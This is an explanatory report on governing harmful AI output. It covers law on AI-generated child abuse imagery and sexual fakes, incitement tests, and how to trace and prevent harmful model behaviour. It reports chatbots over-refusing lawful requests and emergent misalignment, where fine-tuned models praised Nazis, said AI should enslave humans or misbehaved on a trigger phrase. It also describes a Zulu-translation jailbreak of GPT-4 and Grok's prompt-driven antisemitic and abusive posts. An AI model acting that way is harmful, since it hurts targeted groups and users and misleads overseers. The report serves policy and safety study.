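In the UK, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse material, whether or not the child exists. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, guidance for England and Wales, tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If so, the law treats it like a photograph, and it only has to be indecent, which is a lower standard than obscene. Cartoons, drawings and other images that do not look like photographs fall under a different offence, which requires them to be pornographic and also "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". A child is anyone under 18, and there is no exception for material kept at home.

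The UK rule is easier to apply because a reviewer does not have to find out whether a child is real. The IWF (Internet Watch Foundation), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, tells professionals that they are not responsible for working out how someone made an image. But the rule also means that a person can go to prison for possessing a picture that involved no child, a result the US Supreme Court thought the government had failed to justify.

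A company with users in both countries can follow the UK rule. The US Constitution limits what the government may punish, but it does not require a company to generate sexual images of invented children.

UK courts interpret "making" an image broadly enough to include opening an email attachment or downloading a picture to a screen. A tester who asks a generator for CSAM to see whether it refuses may therefore commit an offence if it produces an image. The 2026 Act lets the government authorise organisations to possess abuse-image generators for testing, but testers without legal cover should not request CSAM.

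### A decision procedure

A reviewer can sort most requests with four questions:

1. Does the image or text show a real, recognisable person?
2. Is anyone in it a child, or does anyone appear to be one?
3. Is it sexual?
4. If it shows a real adult, did that person agree to this use?

The reviewer should block any sexual output that involves a child, whatever the other answers are. If sexual output shows a real adult, the decision depends on whether that person consented. If everyone in it is an invented adult, the reviewer only has to apply the obscenity test and the operator's own policy.

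| Request | Real person? | Child? | Sexual? | Consent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written love scene between two invented 35-year-olds | No | No | Yes | Not relevant | Lawful adult content unless obscene; allow if the operator's policy does |
| A fake nude made from a colleague's photo | Yes | No | Yes | No evidence of it | NCII; block |
| A sexual picture of an invented child | No | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | CSAM in the UK, and illegal to produce or share in the US if obscene; block |
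| A stranger's holiday photo, edited to put her in a bikini | Yes | No | Depends on context | No evidence of it | May not be NCII in law; block anyway |

The "bikini" edit is the hardest of the four to judge because it shows no nudity. In England and Wales, the law on intimate images covers images of a person in an "intimate state", which the CPS says includes sexual acts and other things that people could consider sexual. A plain picture of someone in swimwear may not meet that definition, but it could if the edit added a suggestive pose or transparent fabric.

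An operator does not have to wait for a court to draw that line. If a user asks an AI tool to undress a clothed stranger in a photo, she would probably object whether or not the result is illegal. Legitimate uses mostly involve photos of the users themselves. A swimwear shop, for example, could let customers try on a bikini virtually after checking that they are the person in the photo.

If the person in the photo is a child, the reviewer should block the edit without asking how suggestive it is. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) similarly asks platforms to review and remove published sexually suggestive images of identified child victims, even when the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

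Age can also be uncertain, because a generated person has no date of birth. English courts leave the question to the jury and do not admit expert evidence on it. A reviewer should treat a figure as a child if either the wording of the request or the figure's apparent age suggests it. Otherwise a user could get around the rule by writing "she is 18" under a picture of someone who looks 12.

### Why an image cannot show consent

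An image does not show whether the person in it consented to its creation or sharing. A woman may be smiling in a picture because the generator added the smile. She may have agreed to the original photograph but not to the edit, or to one man having the picture but not to his friends seeing it. The same file may be lawful on her own website and abusive on her former partner's. A filter that analyses only the image cannot determine whether she consented, however accurately it detects nudity.

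Once an image is online, the best evidence that it is abusive is a complaint from the person it shows. A complaint may be false, but wrongly removing a lawful picture usually does less damage than leaving up an abusive one. The absence of a complaint is little evidence that a picture is harmless, because many victims do not know that the picture exists.

Before a system makes an image, there is nobody to complain, so the reviewer or the operator's software has to use other evidence:

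- the wording of the request, such as "my ex" or "she won't find out"
- the origin of the photo, for instance a screenshot of someone else's profile
- the account's history, especially uploads of many different people
- a match between the photo and a verified picture of the account holder
- a signed release from the person shown

The first three can suggest that consent is missing, but their absence does not prove consent. A user who uploads a colleague's photo and types only "remove the jacket and shirt" reveals very little about whether the colleague agreed. The safest default is therefore to refuse sexual edits of any real person unless the user can show consent. This will frustrate some adults who want to edit their own pictures, including professional performers, but an operator that wants their business can verify them.

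### How much of this material there is

The IWF and NCMEC publish the most detailed figures on AI-generated CSAM. Their figures do not cover sexual fakes of adults, but researchers have published separate estimates of these for Grok.

The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose far more steeply, from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The UK government counts 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385%, which is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was so small.

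These totals also imply that the IWF found fewer AI-generated still images in 2025 than in 2024. A 14% rise to 8,029 items means that it found about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. In 2025, only about 4,600 of the items were stills. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have looked in different places.

The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, not files. The IWF received 491 reports of realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193. It confirmed about 312,000 reports of abuse images that year, so roughly one in 600 involved AI material.

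In the first half of 2026, under-18s in the UK made 420 reports to a service called Report Remove about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may involve ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

The American figures are much larger. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says its hotline received 21.3 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, 1.5 million of them linked to generative AI. But more than 1.1 million of the AI-linked reports came from Amazon, which had detected possible CSAM in training data and supplied nothing that could help identify an offender or victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives "more than 400,000" for the year, apparently leaving out Amazon's reports. The 2024 total was 67,000,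 so reports rose about sixfold by the lower count and 22-fold by the higher.

Even the lower number is a count of reports, not of generated images. Over 200,000 of the reports contained no explanation of how AI was involved. At least 145,000 others concerned users who had put an existing CSAM file into an AI tool without a text prompt. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate new material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.

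Reports measure how much material someone noticed and passed on, which may be very different from how much exists. A person who runs an open-weight model at home and shares nothing will probably never appear in the figures. Police learned of Anderegg only because someone sent images over Instagram and Meta reported it.

The total can also change when reporting habits change, even if behaviour stays the same. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the reports NCMEC received in 2025, so a new scanner at one company can affect the total substantially. New legal duties have a similar effect. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% after Congress made them compulsory, an increase NCMEC attributes largely to that law. Companies also submit many copies of the same files, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique.

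Finally, reviewers have to recognise that AI made the image. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, but the companies that submitted them had flagged only about 11,000. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the IWF looks for obvious mistakes in the imagery, among other signs. As generators make fewer mistakes, analysts may miss more of their output, so the number of images identified as AI-generated could fall even if more are being made.

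### Should mainstream chatbots offer adult content?

Companies disagree about lawful adult content, and OpenAI has changed its plans. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that he wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI then delayed the launch past December. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company still believed in the principle but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

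In March 2026, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from those three groups, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI said it was concentrating on other products. xAI has been more permissive with Grok, which TechSpot describes as known for its "Spicy" mode and looser limits.

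The case for allowing erotica is that adults may lawfully read and write it, and that a story about invented people does not harm anyone it depicts. Bans also tend to block more than erotica. A chatbot that avoids sex altogether may refuse to help a novelist with a love scene or a teenager with a question about contraception. Adults who are refused erotica can find it elsewhere, perhaps from an operator that takes less care over children and consent.

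Opponents worry mostly about users. When Altman made his announcement, OpenAI was already under scrutiny for how ChatGPT affected its users, and some adults were turning to chatbots for intimacy. A sexual relationship with a chatbot could deepen their dependence. Age checks also make mistakes, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a low error rate would let in many children. If a check wrongly passed 1% of ten million teenagers, 100,000 would get access. The law is no obstacle to age checks in the US, where the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in 2025 that requires pornographic websites to verify age.

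The case for allowing sexual text about invented adults is much stronger than the case for allowing sexual images of real people. Altman planned to allow erotica, and said this would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. An operator could reasonably allow the stories, with good age checks, and still refuse to edit photographs. Age checks don't protect the person in the picture, because a verified 40-year-old can still upload a photo of his colleague.

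## Judging whether output incites conflict

The danger of inflammatory output depends so much on its setting that a reviewer who sees only the output can misjudge it. Courts and human rights bodies developed tests for incitement long before generative AI existed, and they assumed that the speaker would be a person.

### The international threshold

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United Nations committee that monitors the treaty has criticised states that failed to pass the necessary laws.

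The United Nations offers lawmakers narrow definitions of hatred, advocacy and incitement. Hatred means intense and irrational enmity towards a group, advocacy requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk for the group's members. Mocking a religion does not qualify as incitement unless it also endangers believers. The danger need not be violence, so a campaign to make landlords turn away tenants of one religion could qualify.

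Experts meeting in Morocco in October 2012 adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime:

- context, meaning the social and political situation at the time
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough
- content and form, including how direct and provocative the speech is
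- extent, including its reach and whether the audience could act on it
- likelihood, meaning a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the group, and how soon

Under later United Nations guidance, speech is a crime only if it meets all six criteria, so vicious wording cannot make up for a lack of intent. Incitement is an inchoate crime, which means it is complete before the harm occurs, so nobody has to act on the speech.

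The threshold is high partly because governments abuse vague laws. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), which contains the plan, describes a widespread pattern in which serious incitement goes unpunished while authorities use incitement laws to persecute minorities.

### The US test

The US threshold, set by the Supreme Court in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), is higher still. A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally where twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said in a speech that if the government continued to suppress white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Only the participants and the film crew were present. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends.

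The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action". Ohio's law punished mere advocacy, so the Court struck it down without deciding whether this speech met the test. The speech probably did not, since the speaker made only a vague threat about the future.

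A post that turns a town against an ethnic group but does not prompt anyone to break the law soon could fall under Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and still be lawful in the US. The US joined the treaty with a reservation to Article 20 to protect its own free speech rules.

### Hate speech below the threshold

Much hateful output meets neither test. A chatbot that calls an ethnic group lazy may insult millions of people without putting any of them in imminent danger. The Rabat Plan recommends that states distinguish three kinds of speech: speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and speech that is intolerant but carries no penalty. According to United Nations guidance, Article 19 of the treaty allows states to restrict some hate speech below the incitement threshold. The restriction must have a basis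 in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate.

Countries regulate hate speech differently. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, cites Canada, which punishes people who wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group, and Japan, whose national law calls hate speech impermissible but sets no penalty. US free-speech protections have no general exception for hate speech. Mei argues that they also cover AI-generated hate speech, which limits what US lawmakers can demand of companies, though companies remain free to refuse to produce it.

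### An author without intentions

When a person calls for an attack, a court can use her messages and plans to infer what she wanted. A language model may produce the same words because its training made them a likely response to a request. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) conclude in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI has no state of mind and that looking for one is largely fruitless.

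The speaker's standing is also hard to assess when a model generates the content. A general or a preacher can influence a crowd because people trust or obey him, but a model holds no office and leads no movement. A user can still exploit someone else's standing, for instance by generating a fake video of the general.

In some cases, nobody may be liable. Henderson and colleagues consider a model that writes a manual for a would-be contract killer, who then follows it. In 1997, a US appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of such a book, but the publisher had admitted that it intended to help criminals, and an AI company is unlikely to make that admission. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that merely knowing ISIS used their ordinary services did not make social media companies liable for one of its attacks. Knowing in general that a model sometimes helps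 criminals would probably not make an AI company liable either.

The user is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Someone who asks for a call to burn down a building and then posts it has an intention and an audience, and the model is no more to blame than a typewriter. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would largely apply the ordinary rules to people who publish what a model wrote. But the user is harder to blame if they asked for something harmless, or if a program published the output before anyone read it. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, for example, appeared on X under the chatbot's own account, so no user had to decide to publish them.

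Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to assess the liability of developers and operators when the program itself has no intent. Courts could presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ask whether the people who designed and ran it took reasonable care. Neither idea is new. In negligence law, for instance, a careless driver's intent does not matter.

US courts require proof of a guilty mind in many speech cases because people who fear punishment may withhold even lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program cannot be frightened into silence and has no political liberty to protect. They are right about the program, but a company that fears lawsuits may make its model refuse lawful requests, and its users lose something of value.

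Ayres and Balkin illustrate their duty of reasonable care with defamation and copyright. Extending the duty to incitement would conflict with the Rabat Plan if it led to criminal convictions, because the plan rules out convictions based on negligence. Lawmakers could avoid this by using the duty only for civil claims and regulatory penalties, and reserving criminal liability for people who meant to stir up hatred.

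A duty of care would also improve companies' incentives. As Henderson and colleagues point out, if liability depends on what a company knew, studying and correcting a model's harmful answers creates evidence against the company. A company that never checked for such answers might escape liability. Under a duty of care, failing to check could itself be negligent.

A person who alters a model for a hateful purpose is easier to hold responsible. Henderson and colleagues mention someone who fine-tuned a model on hate speech from 4chan and had it post there automatically. His choice of training material is at least some evidence of what he expected the model to write.

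Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has looked for a law that would apply to such people. He wrote that only human beings can commit terrorism offences and that it is hard to identify anyone legally responsible for a chatbot's statements, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) examines seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI and considers radicalisation by chatbots the most difficult.

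Hall proposes an offence of making a computer program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. Computer Weekly reports that he also expects extremists to use powerful general models instead of building their own, and admits that a program's purpose would be hard to prove. The offence would therefore cover a bot built to stir up hatred but miss most of the misuse he expects. As home secretary, Mahmood (2025) agreed in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that terrorism law is difficult to apply to AI developers, and wrote that her department was considering legislation.

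In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. This evidence is more relevant to an agent that runs a propaganda campaign for weeks than to a chatbot that writes one post on request.

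None of these proposals fits private conversations easily. The John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* recounts how Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after discussing his plan with a chatbot called Sarai. Advocacy in the UN's sense is public, so Article 20(2) would probably not have covered the chatbot's messages even if a human had written them. Ordinary criminal law on encouraging an offence could have applied to a human author, but these messages came from a chatbot.

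### The same image in two cities

In an invented example, a man generates a realistic picture of a church fire that never happened, with three men in the dress of a religious minority running away. He posts it to 20,000 followers with the caption "They did this tonight. Are we going to let them?"

In a calm city, the religious groups get along and there has been no recent violence. In a tense city, someone was stabbed two days ago, rumours are spreading that the minority is to blame, and a crowd is gathering near its prayer house.

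| Factor | Calm city | Tense city |
|---|---|---|
| Context | No recent violence | A stabbing, rumours and a crowd |
| Speaker | A local man with 20,000 followers | The same man, but frightened residents now rely on him for news |
| Intent | Unclear; he may only want attention | Easier to infer if he knew about the crowd |
| Content and form | False and hostile, with no explicit call to violence | The same |
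| Extent | Public, 20,000 followers | The same number, but some are near the prayer house |
| Likelihood | Low; residents can see that the church is standing | High; an attack could follow within the hour |

In the calm city, the post is a hateful lie that a platform may well remove, but it is probably not criminal incitement. In the tense city, it could meet all six criteria if the prosecutor can prove intent. Under *Brandenburg*, the crowd would help show that violence was imminent and likely. The defence would answer that the man asked a question and did not tell anyone to attack.

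Other details could change the result. A journalist who shows the crowd the same picture with "FAKE" written across it is trying to prevent violence. If an automated account posts the original without anyone choosing or reading it, the prayer house is in just as much danger, but a prosecution may fail for lack of intent.

A platform should not wait until a post is criminal before removing it. Intent is essential for deciding whether to punish someone, but how likely a post is to incite conflict and how many people it could reach matter more for deciding whether to remove it. The operator of an image generator has a harder task because it has to decide before it knows where the picture will appear. A still made for a film can later start a rumour. The operator could refuse realistic pictures of religious or ethnic groups committing attacks, which would inconvenience some film-makers, or refuse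 them only in places where violence has broken out.

### AI-generated content in real conflicts

In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) examined the murders that preceded the UK riots of 2024. On July 29, Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media posts soon falsely claimed that the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The next evening, rioting broke out near a Southport mosque and later spread to other towns.

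AI-generated pictures circulated alongside the rumours. The Guardian described one that showed bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one waving a knife, behind a crying child. It had about 900,000 views on X.

The number of views does not show whether any rioter saw the picture, or would have stayed at home without it. The false story about the attacker was simple enough for anyone to write without AI. People also wrote incitement themselves, including a woman who received a 31-month sentence for a post urging people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. AI may have made the rumours more vivid, but there is little evidence that the riots depended on it.

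Prosecutors did not charge the rioters under terrorism law. Hall considers this wise, partly because ordinary charges led to faster convictions.

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat found that it had spread widely on X and that Indian news organisations had picked it up. The claim had more authority coming from a military spokesman than it would have had in an anonymous post. But the two countries were already attacking each other, and nobody has shown that the video changed a military decision.

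A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had over 100 million views in total. One person can account for several views, and many viewers probably lived far from the fighting.

To show that a fake caused violence, an investigator would need evidence that the attackers had seen it beforehand and that it affected what they did. Messages on seized phones could establish the order of events. Comparing towns where the fake spread early with similar towns where it did not could help establish whether it contributed to the violence, although people may share more rumours where trouble is already likely.

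### How far AI-written text shifts attitudes

Experiments can show what AI output causes, but only for effects milder than violence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

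Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 US election. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points.

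A meta-analysis of seven studies by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), which Mei cites, found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI models and people, though results varied considerably from study to study.

The participants in these experiments had consented, and the researchers measured their opinions about policies and candidates. No ethics committee would allow a test of whether a chatbot can persuade people to burn down a hostel. Nor can we infer much from an average shift of four points about the few people in an angry crowd who might start the violence. For incitement, the ease of producing text with AI may matter more than the text's eloquence, because one person can quickly produce a hundred versions of a rumour in several languages.

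### How often models write hateful material

Some early models produced bigotry that nobody had asked for. Abid and colleagues (2021, cited by Henderson and colleagues) found that GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism in nearly a quarter of the outputs they examined. Developers have since trained chatbots to avoid such answers and refuse many requests for them, with uneven success.

In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published scores for six chatbots based on more than 25,000 chats. On a scale from 0 to 100, Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 and xAI's Grok last with 21. The scores measure how well the models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims, not how often they produced hateful material. The League decided what to count as hateful and included anti-Zionist claims, some of which other people consider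 legitimate political opinion. Newer versions have since replaced the models it tested.

An operator that wants to know how often its own model complies with harmful requests has to test it on a fixed set of them and count how many it fulfils. The operator should report results for violent groups' propaganda separately from those for crude jokes. Otherwise, a model that refuses a thousand requests for crude jokes but writes ten effective recruitment posts would look safe because its overall compliance rate would be low.

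### Errors in both directions

A model that refuses a hateful request in English may fulfil it in another language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with under 1% for the English originals. GPT-4 is now old, so the figure does not describe current models, but operators should not assume that the gap has closed. Some of the worst ethnic violence of recent decades, including in Rwanda and Myanmar, happened in countries where most people speak languages with far less online text than English.

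Safeguards can also block people who have good reasons to use hateful material. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Brandenburg* reprints the Klan leader's speech and, in a footnote, a list of racist remarks from the rally. A filter that blocked every text with a slur would block this opinion, one of the most important American rulings on free speech. Satirists need to imitate bigots, and someone who rebuts Holocaust denial usually has to state the claim first.

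In 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, gave chatbots 140 requests on controversial subjects they considered lawful to discuss. The chatbots refused more than 40% of them. All refused to write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sports, but most would write one in favour. By April 2025 some models had become more open, according to the think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), which attributes many of the earlier restrictions to vague company rules.

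Testers can look for both errors by writing requests in pairs. One request might ask for a leaflet urging readers to drive out a minority, and the other for a school lesson on how such leaflets worked in the 1930s. The model should refuse the leaflet and write the lesson. Native speakers should write the pairs for each language the operator serves, because a translated test may miss local slurs and wrongly flag harmless words that resemble English ones.

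## Finding the cause of harmful output and preventing it before release

When a tester finds a harmful answer, someone has to work out which part of the system caused it. Otherwise a developer may spend months retraining a model when deleting one sentence from the system prompt would have fixed the problem, or an operator may keep rewriting the prompt when the fault is in the model's weights.

The basic method is to repeat the same requests many times while changing one part of the system and keeping the rest fixed. Suppose a chatbot writes something hateful in 40 of 500 test conversations, but in only one of 500 after the developer removes the system prompt. The prompt is then part of the cause, but probably not all of it, since the model must have learned to write such things somewhere.

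| What the tester sees | Likely source | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The fault appears with neutral requests, in many wordings, with or without a system prompt | Training data | Test the model as it was before fine-tuning |
| The fault begins with a new version of the model, perhaps on topics the new training never covered | Fine-tuning | Run the previous version on the same requests |
| The fault begins suddenly, although nobody has changed the model | System prompt or context | Restore the old prompt, then remove lines one at a time |
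| The model behaves as before, but more harmful output reaches users | Filter | Look up the scores the filter gave to the items that passed |
| The same model causes no trouble in another product | Product design or prompt | Compare the two products' features and instructions |

Outsiders can do little of this with a hosted model, because they usually cannot remove its system prompt or run an older version.

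### Training data

A model learns the associations common in its training data. If most photographs captioned "nurse" show women, an image generator asked for a nurse will tend to draw a woman unless it is corrected. Such faults appear as strong defaults. In Balestri's tests, for example, nearly all the people drawn by two commercial generators were white.

Developers can add missing examples to the training data or remove harmful ones. To find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they compare each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images. This only catches copies of known images, so they also use a classifier, a program trained to recognise new ones. In *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues ran both checks on adult pornography datasets before using them in an experiment. They used a tool from Thorn, a US child-protection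 charity that took part in the research.

A model trained without any abuse images may still be able to make them by combining what it has learned from separate pictures of children and of adult pornography. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested a more drastic remedy, which is to remove all pictures of children from the training data. Since the researchers could not lawfully work with CSAM, they used "child wearing glasses" as a stand-in and tried to obtain such pictures from models trained on filtered data. Detectors missed some of the children in the data, and the filtered models could still produce the stand-in after a few more attempts. Further training on pictures of children also restored the ability.

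The stand-in is imperfect, because nobody has trained models to refuse requests for pictures of glasses. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on data filtering alone. Filtering also makes a model less useful, since a generator trained on almost no images of children will be bad at illustrating a birthday party. It is easier to justify when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because people can then more easily remove safeguards added later.

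### Fine-tuning

Developers use fine-tuning to correct what a model learned from its data, but it can introduce new faults. The correction may go too far, as it did with Gemini's historical images. It may also affect the model's output on subjects that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover.

The best-known evidence of this comes from *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples included nothing about politics, race or violence. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as its views on gender roles or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended violence, some said that AI should enslave humans,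 and some named leading Nazis as dinner guests. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In two control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code stayed harmless, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the change. The most likely explanation is that training on answers that secretly harm the user strengthened a general tendency towards malicious behaviour, which affected other subjects.

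The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, so it can't be used to predict how often such a model would give harmful answers in ordinary conversation. The effect also varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers about 5% of the time.

Other teams have since reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. The effect occurred even in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour, so a developer who notices the problem can often repair it with little extra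 training.

Avoiding the problem in the first place is harder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, which control how strongly each example changes the weights. They found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They also recorded the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question) before the narrow training, and these helped to predict how harmful its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The damage varied between questions, so a few harmless answers are weak evidence that a model is safe.

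A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own sales conversations, for example, should therefore test it on subjects unrelated to sales as well as on the kinds of prompts customers will use. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase, so a test without that phrase would have missed the fault.

### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

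If bad behaviour can spread from code to politics, good behaviour might spread as well. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the company's older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone differs considerably from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

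Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. If a developer finds 200 hateful answers, trains the model to refuse the requests that produced them and then tests it on similar requests, the model may get an excellent score even though the developer hasn't fixed much.

Less encouragingly, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over better than others, because Lindsey was describing how often training falls short. Neither studied slurs or sexual images specifically. Separate evidence shows gaps there, including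 the hateful requests in Zulu that got past GPT-4 and the prejudice against African American English that remained after models had learned to speak positively about Black people.

### System prompt and context

A system prompt takes effect immediately for all users, so an error in it can suddenly change a model's behaviour without any retraining. Context, which is everything else the model receives with a request, such as earlier messages, search results or posts in a thread, can also cause sudden changes. xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X, had serious failures of this kind in May and July 2025.

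On May 14, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white people are victims of an extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours. xAI later said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

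xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It was also the second such incident that year. In February, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI's engineering chief blamed an employee who had acted alone.

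After the May incident, xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a "24/7 monitoring team", as quoted by SpaceDaily. It then posted the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Grok also questioned how many Jews had died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not said whether the same change caused this.

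The July failure was worse. Musk had complained that Grok's answers were too left-wing, and on July 4 he announced that xAI had significantly "improved" Grok. New instructions told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white hate". It also insulted the Polish prime minister in obscene terms and, at users' request, wrote detailed fantasies about raping a Minnesota lawyer.

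X deleted many of the posts, and by that evening Grok had stopped replying in text. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day.

On July 12, xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said an update to the software that fed instructions to the X account, separate from the language model, had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including one to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which made Grok likely to answer extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing the results. It deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt. On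 July 15 it put the "politically incorrect" instruction back, which suggests it did not regard that instruction as the main cause.

Others looked for the cause in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. In *Generative AI Output Oversight*, the think tank American Action Forum also suspected biased data, and thought xAI had probably weakened its safeguards on purpose or failed to apply them properly.

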